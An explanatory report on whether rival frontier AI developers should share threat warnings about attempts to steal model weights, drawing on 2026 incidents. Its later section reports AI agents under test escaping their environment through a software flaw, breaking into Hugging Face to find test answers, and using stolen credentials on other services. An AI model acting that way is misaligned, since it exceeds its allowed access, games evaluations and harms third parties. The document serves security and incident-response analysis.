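# Whether rival frontier AI developers should warn one another about attacks on model weights

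## Model weights, the people who want them and the companies that hold them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. To train a model, a company runs large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the numbers over weeks or months until the outputs improve. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. A small group of companies, the frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete for customers and researchers, and the same intruders may be after their weights. Whether a developer that has suffered an attack should warn its rivals depends first on what the weights are worth, who wants them and how a thief might reach them.

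In computer security, exfiltration means copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission. A threat actor is the person, group or state behind an attack.

### What a stolen copy is worth

Finding the right weights for a model is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that a thief who has the weights has the model's capabilities, without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. The thief can also modify the model and build on it. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

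A thief would still need a good deal of advanced hardware to run a frontier model, and would not learn from the weights how to train the next one. Toner treats the methods, data and chips behind a model as separate secrets, each with its own weak points. A stolen copy therefore probably loses commercial value as developers release better models. It may remain useful for doing harm for longer, because the safeguards a developer builds around a commercial service do not apply to someone running a private copy. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in its 2024 report on securing weights that a thief would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them.

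The harm that stolen weights might do has changed quickly. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told The New York Times that the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands (*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024, reprinted in The Star). In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its potential for cyberattacks (Kannegieter, *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*). A developer can restrict who uses such a model only while no one else has the weights.

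The size of the file gives some protection. Toner puts it at several terabytes for a leading model, which makes exfiltration "non-trivial but possible". Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a four-terabyte file would take about nine hours to copy at full speed, and a thief trying to avoid attention would have to go slower. That gives the developer time to notice, and the developer can also cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker can smuggle a large language model's weights out of a data centre more easily by compressing them. Developers also cannot keep the weights offline, because the computers that answer customers' requests need them.

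### The companies and what they share

In April 2026, Toner named Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok as examples of the frontier. The same four companies belong on any list for late 2026. Meta also trains large models and buys from some of the same suppliers, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are close behind the American companies. Many of the Chinese companies publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them. The leading American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model.

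These rivals are connected through their staff, suppliers and cloud providers. An important training method may fit into a sentence or two, as Toner pointed out, and researchers who change jobs often take such secrets with them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all customers of Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). By the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had contracts for computing capacity with both Amazon and Microsoft, so a serious weakness at either cloud provider could matter to both developers.

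Rival frontier AI developers probably share attackers too. The clearest public sign is a September 2026 warning from three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, that six China-based firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The warning shows that one set of companies took an interest in all four developers. It doesn't show that anyone has tried to break into all four, because it describes distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

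Distillation means using the outputs of a stronger model, the "teacher", to train a weaker one, the "student". Developers routinely do this with their own models; Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones. Adversarial distillation is training a model on another company's outputs, collected against that company's terms. The perpetrator is usually a paying customer who sends the model many requests and keeps the answers. No weights leave the developer's systems, and Toner is firm that the technique cannot reproduce a model wholesale, but it supplies training data and lets the copier speed up or skip some stages of development. Stealing weights requires access to the file that contains them, and gives the thief the model itself. After distillation, the evidence a victim could pass on is mostly suspicious accounts and patterns of use, whereas after an intrusion it is traces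 left inside the company's own network.

### Routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 study is the field's standard description of how model weights might be stolen. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study identified 38 distinct attack vectors, or ways of reaching or taking the weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It also defined five security levels, with a preliminary set of protections for each. A defence that stops a criminal gang may do little against an intelligence service, so a developer has to decide which attackers it means to withstand.

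Most of the routes fall under four broad headings. The most familiar is intrusion over a network. An attacker may exploit a software flaw that the company has not yet fixed, though a fix exists, or a "zero-day", a flaw that has no fix yet. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's digest of the RAND study, lists these two methods first and the theft of login credentials next. An attacker with a valid login may not need a software flaw.

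Insiders already have access. An employee may copy files for personal gain or for someone else, and an outside power may bribe or threaten a person the company trusts. An attacker can also reach the developer indirectly, by tampering with a supplier's software or service and waiting for the developer to install it or connect to it. Finally, someone with physical access to the machines in a data centre, or to hardware on its way there, may be able to get round protections that work well against an intruder on the network.

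RAND has extended this work twice in 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), published in July, applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind a model and finds 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread over code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. RAND's latest report on weights, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes a design for facilities at Security Level 5, the top of the 2024 scale. These would run trained models while protecting them from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the facility's systems into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for communication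 between the parts behave as intended. The facilities would have to be purpose-built, since a developer could not get the same protection by adding a few products to an ordinary data centre.

### The public record of thefts

In the earliest well-known case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from an online employee discussion forum. Two people familiar with the incident described it to The New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, and said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. The hacker therefore took ideas about how to make models, the kind of secret that RAND now calls algorithmic insights. OpenAI's executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties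 to a foreign government, and no information about customers or partners had been stolen.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from the company's network to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the material to a personal computer. By then Ding had founded an AI company in China and was telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The documents described Google's specialised AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would help a rival build the equipment used to train and run models. The trade secrets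 listed by the department do not include the weights of any Google model.

Accounts of the Ding case from early 2026 are now partly out of date. In January a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade secret counts stand (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The judge considered the recommended range of zero to six months too light for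 the offence (Rosen, 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). As it stands, the case establishes theft by an employee for a commercial venture, but not an operation on behalf of a state.

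The Mercor breach of 2026 came through a supplier's supplier. In March a hacking group known as TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials from computers that ran it. Developers found and removed it within hours, but programs download LiteLLM millions of times a day. The attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such campaigns, reports that Mercor was the first victim to come forward officially.

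It is much less certain what the thieves took from Mercor. The company confirmed the breach and its link to LiteLLM. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. Nolan reported that Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claims. Toner's testimony presents the four-terabyte figure as fact, but it comes from the gang, which had a reason to exaggerate. Kannegieter cautioned that nobody outside knew how much of the stolen data was valuable training data and how much was personal information about the experts. The alleged asking price was $1 million for non-exclusive use, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

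Mercor's customers worried that its files might reveal how each of them trains its models. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, as reported in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). One poisoned library had thus given at least three competitors the same security problem in the same week. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes, which is about the size that Toner gives for a frontier model's weights. If the claim is true, a criminal gang moved that much data out of an AI company. The comparison applies only to size, however, because Mercor presumably did not guard its files as a frontier developer guards its weights.

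As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. Toner's April list of thefts from the AI industry gives examples of stolen methods (OpenAI), hardware designs (Google) and training data (Mercor), but not of a stolen model. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such theft has taken place. The intrusion at OpenAI stayed out of the news for more than a year even though the whole staff had heard of it, and a capable state attacker would try to copy the weights without the developer finding out.

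## What one developer can tell another about an attack

A developer that detects an intruder usually has only fragments of evidence at first, such as an unfamiliar file on a server or a connection to an unknown address. Even fragments may help another frontier developer find the same intruder in its own network. A threat warning, which tells another organisation about an attacker or method it may face, can range from a single network address to a long forensic report. Adding detail to the warning reveals more about the sender.

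### The contents of a warning

Most warnings begin with indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an intrusion, such as a network address or file signature, that others can search for. A fuller warning could also describe how the attacker works, which weakness they used to get in and who they might be. The table lists seven possible items, roughly from least to most revealing. The order can vary by case, since disclosing a flaw could reveal much more about the sender if the flaw is in software the sender wrote than if it is in widely used software.

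| Item | What the recipient can do with it | How soon it goes stale | What it reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Search current traffic and old logs, and block matches | Often by the attacker's next campaign | That it found an intruder, and roughly when |
| The attacker's methods | Look for the same behaviour, even from new addresses | Slowly, because new methods cost the attacker effort | How far the intruder got, and what its monitoring can see |
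| The weakness used | Install a fix, or isolate the affected product | Once the recipient has closed the gap | Which products it relies on, and where it was exposed |
| The suspected actor | Judge how skilled and persistent the attacker will be | Slowly, though the attribution may be wrong | How good its intelligence is, and perhaps who supplied it |
| What the actor was after | Guard its own equivalent more closely | When the attacker's interests change | What it holds that is worth stealing |
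| Whether the attack succeeded | Judge whether similar defences would hold | Hardly at all, though early answers are unreliable | That its security failed, if it did |
| Which model the thief took | Work out what the thief can now do | When the model's abilities are no longer unusual | The scale of its loss |

Some indicators last much longer than others. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom. A hash identifies one file exactly, but an attacker can produce a different hash by making a trivial change to the file. Network addresses and domain names are harder to replace. The traces that an attack leaves on machines and networks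 rank higher still, followed by the attacker's tools and, at the top, the attacker's whole way of working.

An intruder's methods are among the hardest things for a defender to discover. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open exchange for threat data, held about 5.5 million file hashes but only 631 entries for groups of attackers, which it distinguishes by their combinations of methods. A developer that has worked out an intruder's methods therefore has information its peers probably can't get elsewhere.

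An old indicator can still help a recipient search its stored logs for a past break-in. If an intruder used the same server against two developers in March and the first sent the server's address to the second in May, the second could still discover the attack. This works only if the second developer kept its logs from March and the intruder did not tamper with them.

A useful set of indicators can be very small. Paine and colleagues describe one that industry and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compiled against APT33, a hacking group that analysts believe is state-sponsored. It contained nine file hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names. However, APT33's techniques were fairly simple for a state-backed group. A more careful attacker could use new servers and files for each victim, in which case one developer's list might match nothing on another's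 systems.

Recipients also need context. An address may belong to an innocent company whose hacked server still provides a legitimate service, and a recipient that blocks the address automatically could cut off that service. If the sender explains what part the address played in the attack and when it was last active, the recipient can decide whether to block it, watch it or record any contact.

The sender can limit what it gives away. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, written for the US standards agency NIST, warn that security logs can expose what an organisation can detect. An attacker who learns this may switch to another method or target. Johnson and colleagues advise sending the addresses of the attacker's servers but removing the sender's own, along with anything that shows the layout of its internal network. They also describe "tear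 line" reports, which separate the indicators from the description of how the sender collected them, so that the sender can share the indicators alone.

Senders can mark a message to show who may see it. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a common scheme, red restricts a message to the people in the exchange. Amber allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with any clients who need the information to protect themselves. Green allows circulation within the sector, and white allows publication. Between rival developers, amber on its own would be too loose, because the recipient's organisation includes the people who build competing models. The protocol lets senders add their own limits, so a developer could restrict an amber message to the recipient's security team.

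A sender could also stay anonymous. Johnson and colleagues point out that anonymity lowers the risk to the sender's reputation but gives recipients less reason to trust the message, and that recipients may not be able to tell whether two reports come from independent sources. Anonymity might not last anyway, because there are so few frontier developers. If a warning mentions an attempt on the weights of a leading closed model, only a handful of developers could be the victim.

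### Threat warnings and loss notices

A loss notice is a message saying that someone has stolen a particular model's weights. A threat warning helps the recipient keep the same attacker out, while a loss notice helps people prepare for what the thief might do with the model. The two usually have different readers. A loss notice is for downstream defenders, meaning anyone who has to protect people or systems against uses of a stolen model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for instance, they might include the security staff of a bank or hospital. They need to know what the model can do, and have little use for the address of the server that received the stolen weights.

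A developer can send either message without the other. A failed break-in may yield an excellent threat warning even though the developer has lost nothing. The reverse happens in one of Johnson and colleagues' illustrative scenarios. A retailer sends its customers a loss notice saying that criminals have stolen their personal information, but it does not release details of how the attack worked, so other retailers get no threat warning. In the following weeks the same methods succeed against several of them.

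Either message can include whether an attack succeeded. A developer might tell a peer that an intruder got past a certain kind of login protection, without naming a model or admitting that any data was taken. In May 2026, for example, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages through the widely used software library TanStack. OpenAI later disclosed that the attack had affected two employees' devices and that limited credentials had been taken from some of its internal code repositories, according to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property. The disclosure could show a peer how far the attack had reached inside a frontier developer, but it was not a loss notice, because OpenAI did not report any theft of weights.

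The two messages also differ in timing. A warning is most useful when sent early, and a developer can send one before it knows whether anything was taken. It can send a loss notice only after establishing that a copy was made and of which model. That may take weeks, but the notice stays relevant for as long as the stolen model is dangerous.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit funded by leading AI developers, through which its members share safety and security information. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates the three activities in its title, which people often treat as one. The brief describes information sharing as an ongoing, two-way exchange that depends on trust. Participants share what they know in anticipation of future risks, without waiting for a particular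 event.

Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body after an event that meets set criteria. The information normally flows one way, and the duty to report usually comes from a law, regulation or agreement. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum told a workshop at NIST (2026) that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time and often under great pressure. The affected developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it. The Forum lists lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies as outsiders who may help, but it does not list peer developers.

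An urgent warning to a rival resembles information sharing, reporting and incident response in some ways. It goes to a peer, as in information sharing, and the Forum's agreement covers indicators and attack methods. But a particular event prompts it, as in reporting, and the sender may not expect anything in return. It is sent during incident response, but the recipient is not helping to contain the sender's incident. The brief also names "affected parties" among those who take part in a response, and a rival might qualify if the same intruder had broken into its systems. When a warning would be most useful, however, neither company knows whether that has happened.

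A developer might therefore have a team for each activity and still have nobody responsible for warning a rival while an attack is under way. The response team is busy with the intruder, and the people who run regular exchanges may not know about the attack yet. Those who deal with regulators are working out whether they must report it. The Forum warns that organisations will hold back information if sharing it exposes them to reporting duties. It regards voluntary sharing as the better channel for near misses and other early signs that fall short of a reportable incident, which would include many failed attacks on weights.

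Johnson and colleagues' general solution is to agree on contacts, procedures and rules for handling shared information before an attack. In another of their scenarios, two business partners have connected networks. Staff at one company notice strange traffic from the other and notify it, as their contract requires. The second company then isolates a hacked server and finds the flaw that let the attacker in. They respond quickly because their security teams already know each other and have a process to follow. Rival AI developers seldom have connected networks, but two of them may well depend on the same supplier.

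### One supplier, two developers

Suppose developers A and B both use a software library from the same supplier, and an attacker slips malicious code into an update. Two attacks on the LiteLLM library in 2026 suggest how quickly events could unfold. In the March attack, which led to the breach at Mercor, the malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). In October an attacker struck the library again. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the malicious package stayed up for about two hours and that users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Within roughly four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they could reach.

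At hour 6, A's monitoring has flagged a machine that was sending data to an unknown server. A's staff have found the malicious file and know which version of the library it came with, the server's address and the time of the first connection. They don't know who the attacker is, whether anything important was taken, or whether the bad update went to all the supplier's customers or was aimed at A alone.

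A could send B those few facts, marked as unconfirmed. It could also ask B not to contact the server, since even looking up an attacker's domain name may reveal that someone is investigating. B could then check whether it had installed the same version. If it had, B would need to block the server and replace every password and key the code could have read, because an attacker as quick as the one in October would already be using them. A should tell the supplier at the same time, because the supplier can withdraw the update and reach customers A doesn't know about.

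By day 3, A has traced the intruder's path from the first machine to an administrator's account, and then towards the servers that hold A's weights. It knows how the intruder hid the traffic and moved between systems. It has also found that one of the addresses it sent to B belongs to an ordinary file-hosting service.

A's second message should begin with that correction, before B blocks a service its own staff need. The description of the intruder's methods is the most valuable part, because B can look for the same behaviour even if the attacker used different servers there. A can describe the behaviour without naming its machines or revealing the layout of its network. It can also say how the attacker got into the supplier's system, if the supplier has confirmed it. By now B may have found something to send back, such as a second server that A missed.

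**By day 30**, outside investigators have finished most of their work. A has a reasonable idea of who the attacker was and what they wanted, and may know whether they copied any weights. Most of the addresses and files from the first message are probably out of date.

The investigation may also have found that the problem began earlier than A first thought. After the October attack on LiteLLM, the project traced the cause to a key it had accidentally exposed in May. It had removed the exposed file at the time but had not cancelled the key. If A shared a discovery like that, B would know to search months of old logs instead of a few days' worth. If A has concluded that its weights were stolen, it also has to decide whether to send a loss notice, and to whom.

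Some facts take much longer than a month to come out. The security company CloudSEK did not publish its estimate of how far the March attack had spread until August. That estimate is a reconstruction of who was exposed, and it still needs independent checking. A developer that waits for the full picture will warn its rival too late for the rival to act on it.

It is harder to say when lawyers would get involved. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that antitrust law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact rivals directly, so they may want to review even the hour-6 message. By day 30 they may also be cautious because disclosure can disrupt an investigation or damage evidence for a later court case.

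### Insiders, shared clouds and a rival's AI agent

A suspected insider is hard to fit into any definition of a threat warning. A might believe that a researcher has been copying confidential files, then learn that the researcher has applied for a job at B. The researcher may be a threat actor, and B may be the next target, so a message to B would count as a warning. But there may be no malicious file or server for B to look for, and the only information B could use is the researcher's name.

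The usual advice on personal data does not help much here, because the threat information is a person's identity. Johnson and colleagues recommend removing personal details that are irrelevant to the threat, and sharing technical indicators where possible. If A is wrong, an innocent person may lose a job on the word of a competitor that had its own reasons for not wanting them to leave. A could still tell B how the copying was done, without naming anyone, so that B can check its controls on new staff. An accusation against a named person is better taken to the police, who can investigate before anyone acts on it.

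If A finds a flaw in a cloud service that B also uses, there may be no attacker to warn B about. The provider needs to know first because only the provider can repair the flaw. Telling B the details before then would mean more people knew how to exploit it, and B could do little beyond moving its weights or watching them more closely. Once someone is using the flaw, B has a strong claim to an immediate warning. A can tell B what to watch for or switch off without explaining how the flaw works.

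Even a report to a cloud provider goes to a competitor if the provider is one of the largest. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds OpenAI and Anthropic both use, are also members of the Forum as AI developers. By contrast, when customers run software on their own machines, they have to install the repair themselves. One example is Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to supply software packages to its test machines. OpenAI reported a flaw in it to the maker, JFrog, on 6 July 2026. Two days later, OpenAI's own AI agents began using another, previously unknown flaw in the program to reach the internet.

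Those agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and the agents went looking for answers to the test. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

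OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the two companies then found the connection. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity in the test environment. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already investigated and replaced two of the same credentials. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI machine. The companies matched their investigations using a handful of indicators, and OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

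Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, but the same thing could happen between two that are. If developer A warned developer B about an intruder that turned out to be B's own agent, the warning would be useful even though B was not under attack, because B could stop the agent and preserve the records. If Hugging Face had the machine's name by 16 July, a private message to OpenAI that day might have identified the source four days sooner.

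If a developer finds the name of a rival's machine in its logs, the rival's AI agent may have escaped, an outside attacker may be working through the rival's hacked systems, or the rival may be spying. Calling the rival is the right response in the first two cases, but it would alert a rival that is spying. The developer can share only the technical indicators and ask whether the rival recognises them.

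The company responsible for the agent can send warnings too. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and promised to notify the services' owners directly. These messages fit the definition of a threat warning only if an AI agent that nobody told to attack counts as an attacker. It should, because the recipient has to do the same searching and blocking whether or not someone ordered the attack.

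Other developers may need to send such warnings. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that the three companies' incidents involved the same outside testing company. If so, the first developer to notice a problem with the tests could have warned the other two, even though no outsider had attacked any of them.

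## The argument for warning rivals that share an attacker

The argument for warning a rival is collective defence, since an attack on one company can give the others information they couldn't have gathered themselves. Cooley's *FTC and DOJ*, a law firm's briefing, gives the example of a company that blocks a phishing campaign and later learns that the attackers had also targeted other companies, "but no one talked until it was over".

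Many people in AI security accept the argument in general terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's promise to share "threat patterns and indicators" through the Frontier Model Forum for collective defence. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. That category includes sharing with governments and the wider industry, so the ranking supports warnings between rivals only indirectly.

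A warning from developer A to developer B prevents a theft only if the attacker targets both developers, the method used on A would also work on B, the warning reaches B before the attacker has finished, and B can act on it.

### One attacker, several developers

The best public evidence that developers share attackers concerns TeamPCP, the gang behind the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) links the group to the breach at Mercor and to the theft of data from OpenAI. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) ties it to a worm, or self-spreading program, that poisoned about 170 software packages that May, including TanStack. The French AI developer Mistral (2026) found that the worm had affected a software developer's device and led to malicious versions of Mistral's packages. In about two months, one group had reached two model developers, OpenAI and Mistral,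 as well as Mercor, a supplier to three model developers.

However, TeamPCP was not specifically targeting AI companies. Police estimate that it compromised more than 1,000 organisations, and Cluley also connects it to a hack of the European Commission's cloud systems. It stole login credentials and demanded ransoms, and neither OpenAI nor Mistral reported an attempt on model weights. A state that wanted weights might choose its targets differently. Outsiders can't easily check because, as Hersman (2026) points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, what governments know about how hostile actors seek frontier capabilities is highly classified. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a centre through which US agencies would give frontier developers some of that knowledge, including attacker profiles and alerts about live operations.

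Rival developers are likely to share attackers because anyone who wants the weights of a leading closed model has only a handful of companies to choose from. Distillation, which involves no break-in, shows a similar pattern. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Chinese firms tried to copy the best features of each leading American model.

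An attacker who fails to steal developer A's weights has an obvious reason to try developer B, while one who succeeds may not need B's weights as well. B might therefore have more reason to expect an attack after a failed attempt on A than after a successful one, although a successful attempt is better evidence that the method works.

### Methods that work twice

The TanStack attack worked on OpenAI, Mistral and the software company Grafana Labs because all three used the same kind of freely available code. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift, with attackers increasingly targeting shared software instead of any single company.

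Attackers also reuse their own tools. In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint uncovered a phishing campaign against a small number of AI experts at an American company. The attackers posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool and attached a file that supposedly gave the details. The campaign was unusually precise, but according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), its malware was nearly identical to files Cisco had found the previous November in attacks on people in Central and East Asia.

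A capable state could work harder to make each attack different. After attackers broke into FireEye, an American security company, in 2020, its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, wrote that they had "tailored their world-class capabilities specifically to target and attack FireEye", in a post that Boing Boing (2020) reprinted. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) warns that attackers now change their servers quickly and use custom malware that runs only in a computer's memory, and concludes that defenders can no longer rely on fixed indicators of compromise alone.

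But a tailored attack can have parts that work elsewhere. The FireEye intruders got in through SolarWinds Orion, a commercial network-monitoring product that many other organisations used. A could also describe the intruder's behaviour, and Kutscher advises defenders to look for signs such as bulk requests for data or odd activity on network equipment. The objection does hold for an attack that relies entirely on software A wrote for itself. B would learn who was interested in weights and how skilled they were, but would have no matching vulnerability to fix.

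### Warnings that arrive in time

In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time between break-in and discovery was 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Mandiant also found that 34% of victims first heard about the intrusion from an external party other than the attacker. A warning from a rival could therefore help a victim find a spy sooner, but these figures do not show when the data was taken. A spy could copy the most valuable files in the first week and then stay to take more.

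The best evidence that early warnings prevent harm comes from ransomware, where criminals encrypt a victim's files and often steal copies too. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes tips about early-stage intrusions and contacts the victims. In early 2023 it reported that it had notified more than 60 organisations since the start of the year, and confirmed that many of them had removed the intruder before any encryption or theft. *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* (DeGrazia) puts the total since late 2022 at more than 4,300 and estimates that the notifications potentially prevented $9 billion in damage. However, CISA had specific signs of an intruder in each victim's network, whereas an AI developer that had been attacked would usually know only that the attacker might be interested in a rival.

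Some attacks move faster than anyone could write a warning. The worm poisoned 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. According to Kutscher, criminals who specialise in breaking in once took a median of more than eight hours to hand their access to another group, but only 22 seconds by 2025. Attackers also begin exploiting a new flaw an estimated average of seven days before a fix is available. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who had AI agents do most of that work.

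A warning can still help after an attacker has stolen a password, because the attacker must then find the servers that hold the weights, get permission to read those files and move terabytes of data without setting off an alarm. At Grafana Labs, malicious code first ran at 19:21 UTC on 11 May 2026, but the thieves did not start copying the company's code until the afternoon of 14 May, so a warning on 12 or 13 May would still have been in time.

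Mistral had less time, but it may have had enough. Outsiders noticed the poisoned TanStack packages within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026), and the malicious Mistral packages did not appear until after 22:00 UTC that day, more than two hours later. Mistral has not said when the worm reached the developer's device. If someone had warned Mistral's security team straight away, the team might have been able to disconnect the device before the worm published anything.

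A can't warn anyone until it has found the intruder itself, and this objection is harder to answer. Companies that detected an intrusion on their own in 2025 took about nine days to do so, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If the attacker goes after both developers in the same week, A's warning will probably arrive when B already has an intruder. The warning could still save B's weights, but only if the attacker is slow to steal them.

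### A recipient that can act

OpenAI has described how it used one such warning. In May 2024, another, unnamed organisation's security team told OpenAI that a suspected China-based group was sending malicious emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after the group, credits Proofpoint for a picture of one of the emails, and the details match the campaign Axios reported.

OpenAI's filters had already kept the emails out of staff inboxes, so the tip did not prevent a break-in. But it led OpenAI to examine the attackers' infrastructure, and OpenAI found and shut down a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the group was using to research software flaws and get help with code. Most companies could not have done this, but a frontier developer may find that an attacker is also its customer, and can then investigate the attacker's accounts.

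Companies can also know about a danger and still fall victim to it. Before the TanStack attack, OpenAI had begun adding protections against poisoned software, including a setting that makes computers wait before installing a newly released package. The two devices the worm infected had not yet received the new settings. Grafana Labs replaced credentials on the day of the attack, but the thieves still had a working one and used it three days later.

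OpenAI had a general reason to expect poisoned packages, but it did not know that TanStack would be next. A specific warning would have let it block that one library on every machine at once, without waiting for a company-wide upgrade to finish. Grafana Labs, by contrast, knew which attack had hit it, but its response was incomplete. More information from a peer would have helped only if it had identified the credential the company had missed.

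A developer that is unsure where an intruder is can still protect its weights by cutting the links between its office network and the servers that hold them, or by lowering the limit on outgoing data. These steps may interrupt research or slow the service for customers, so B must trust A's message enough to accept the disruption.

### What a warning is worth

Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate how much a warning reduces the risk of theft. Some invented numbers can still show how the four premises combine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker who hit A will also target B, and a 20% chance that the same method would then get B's weights. Without a warning, B has a 10% chance of losing its weights to this attacker:

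0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Now suppose that a warning arrives in time in half of the cases in which the attack would have succeeded, and that B manages to close the hole in 80% of those. The warning then prevents 40% of the thefts, and the risk falls to 6%:

0.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.06

The warning lowers the recipient's chance of theft by four percentage points, which means one theft prevented for every 25 warnings. The total benefit grows with the number of recipients. If A warned three peers in the same position, it would prevent an average of 0.12 thefts per attack, or about one for every eight attacks.

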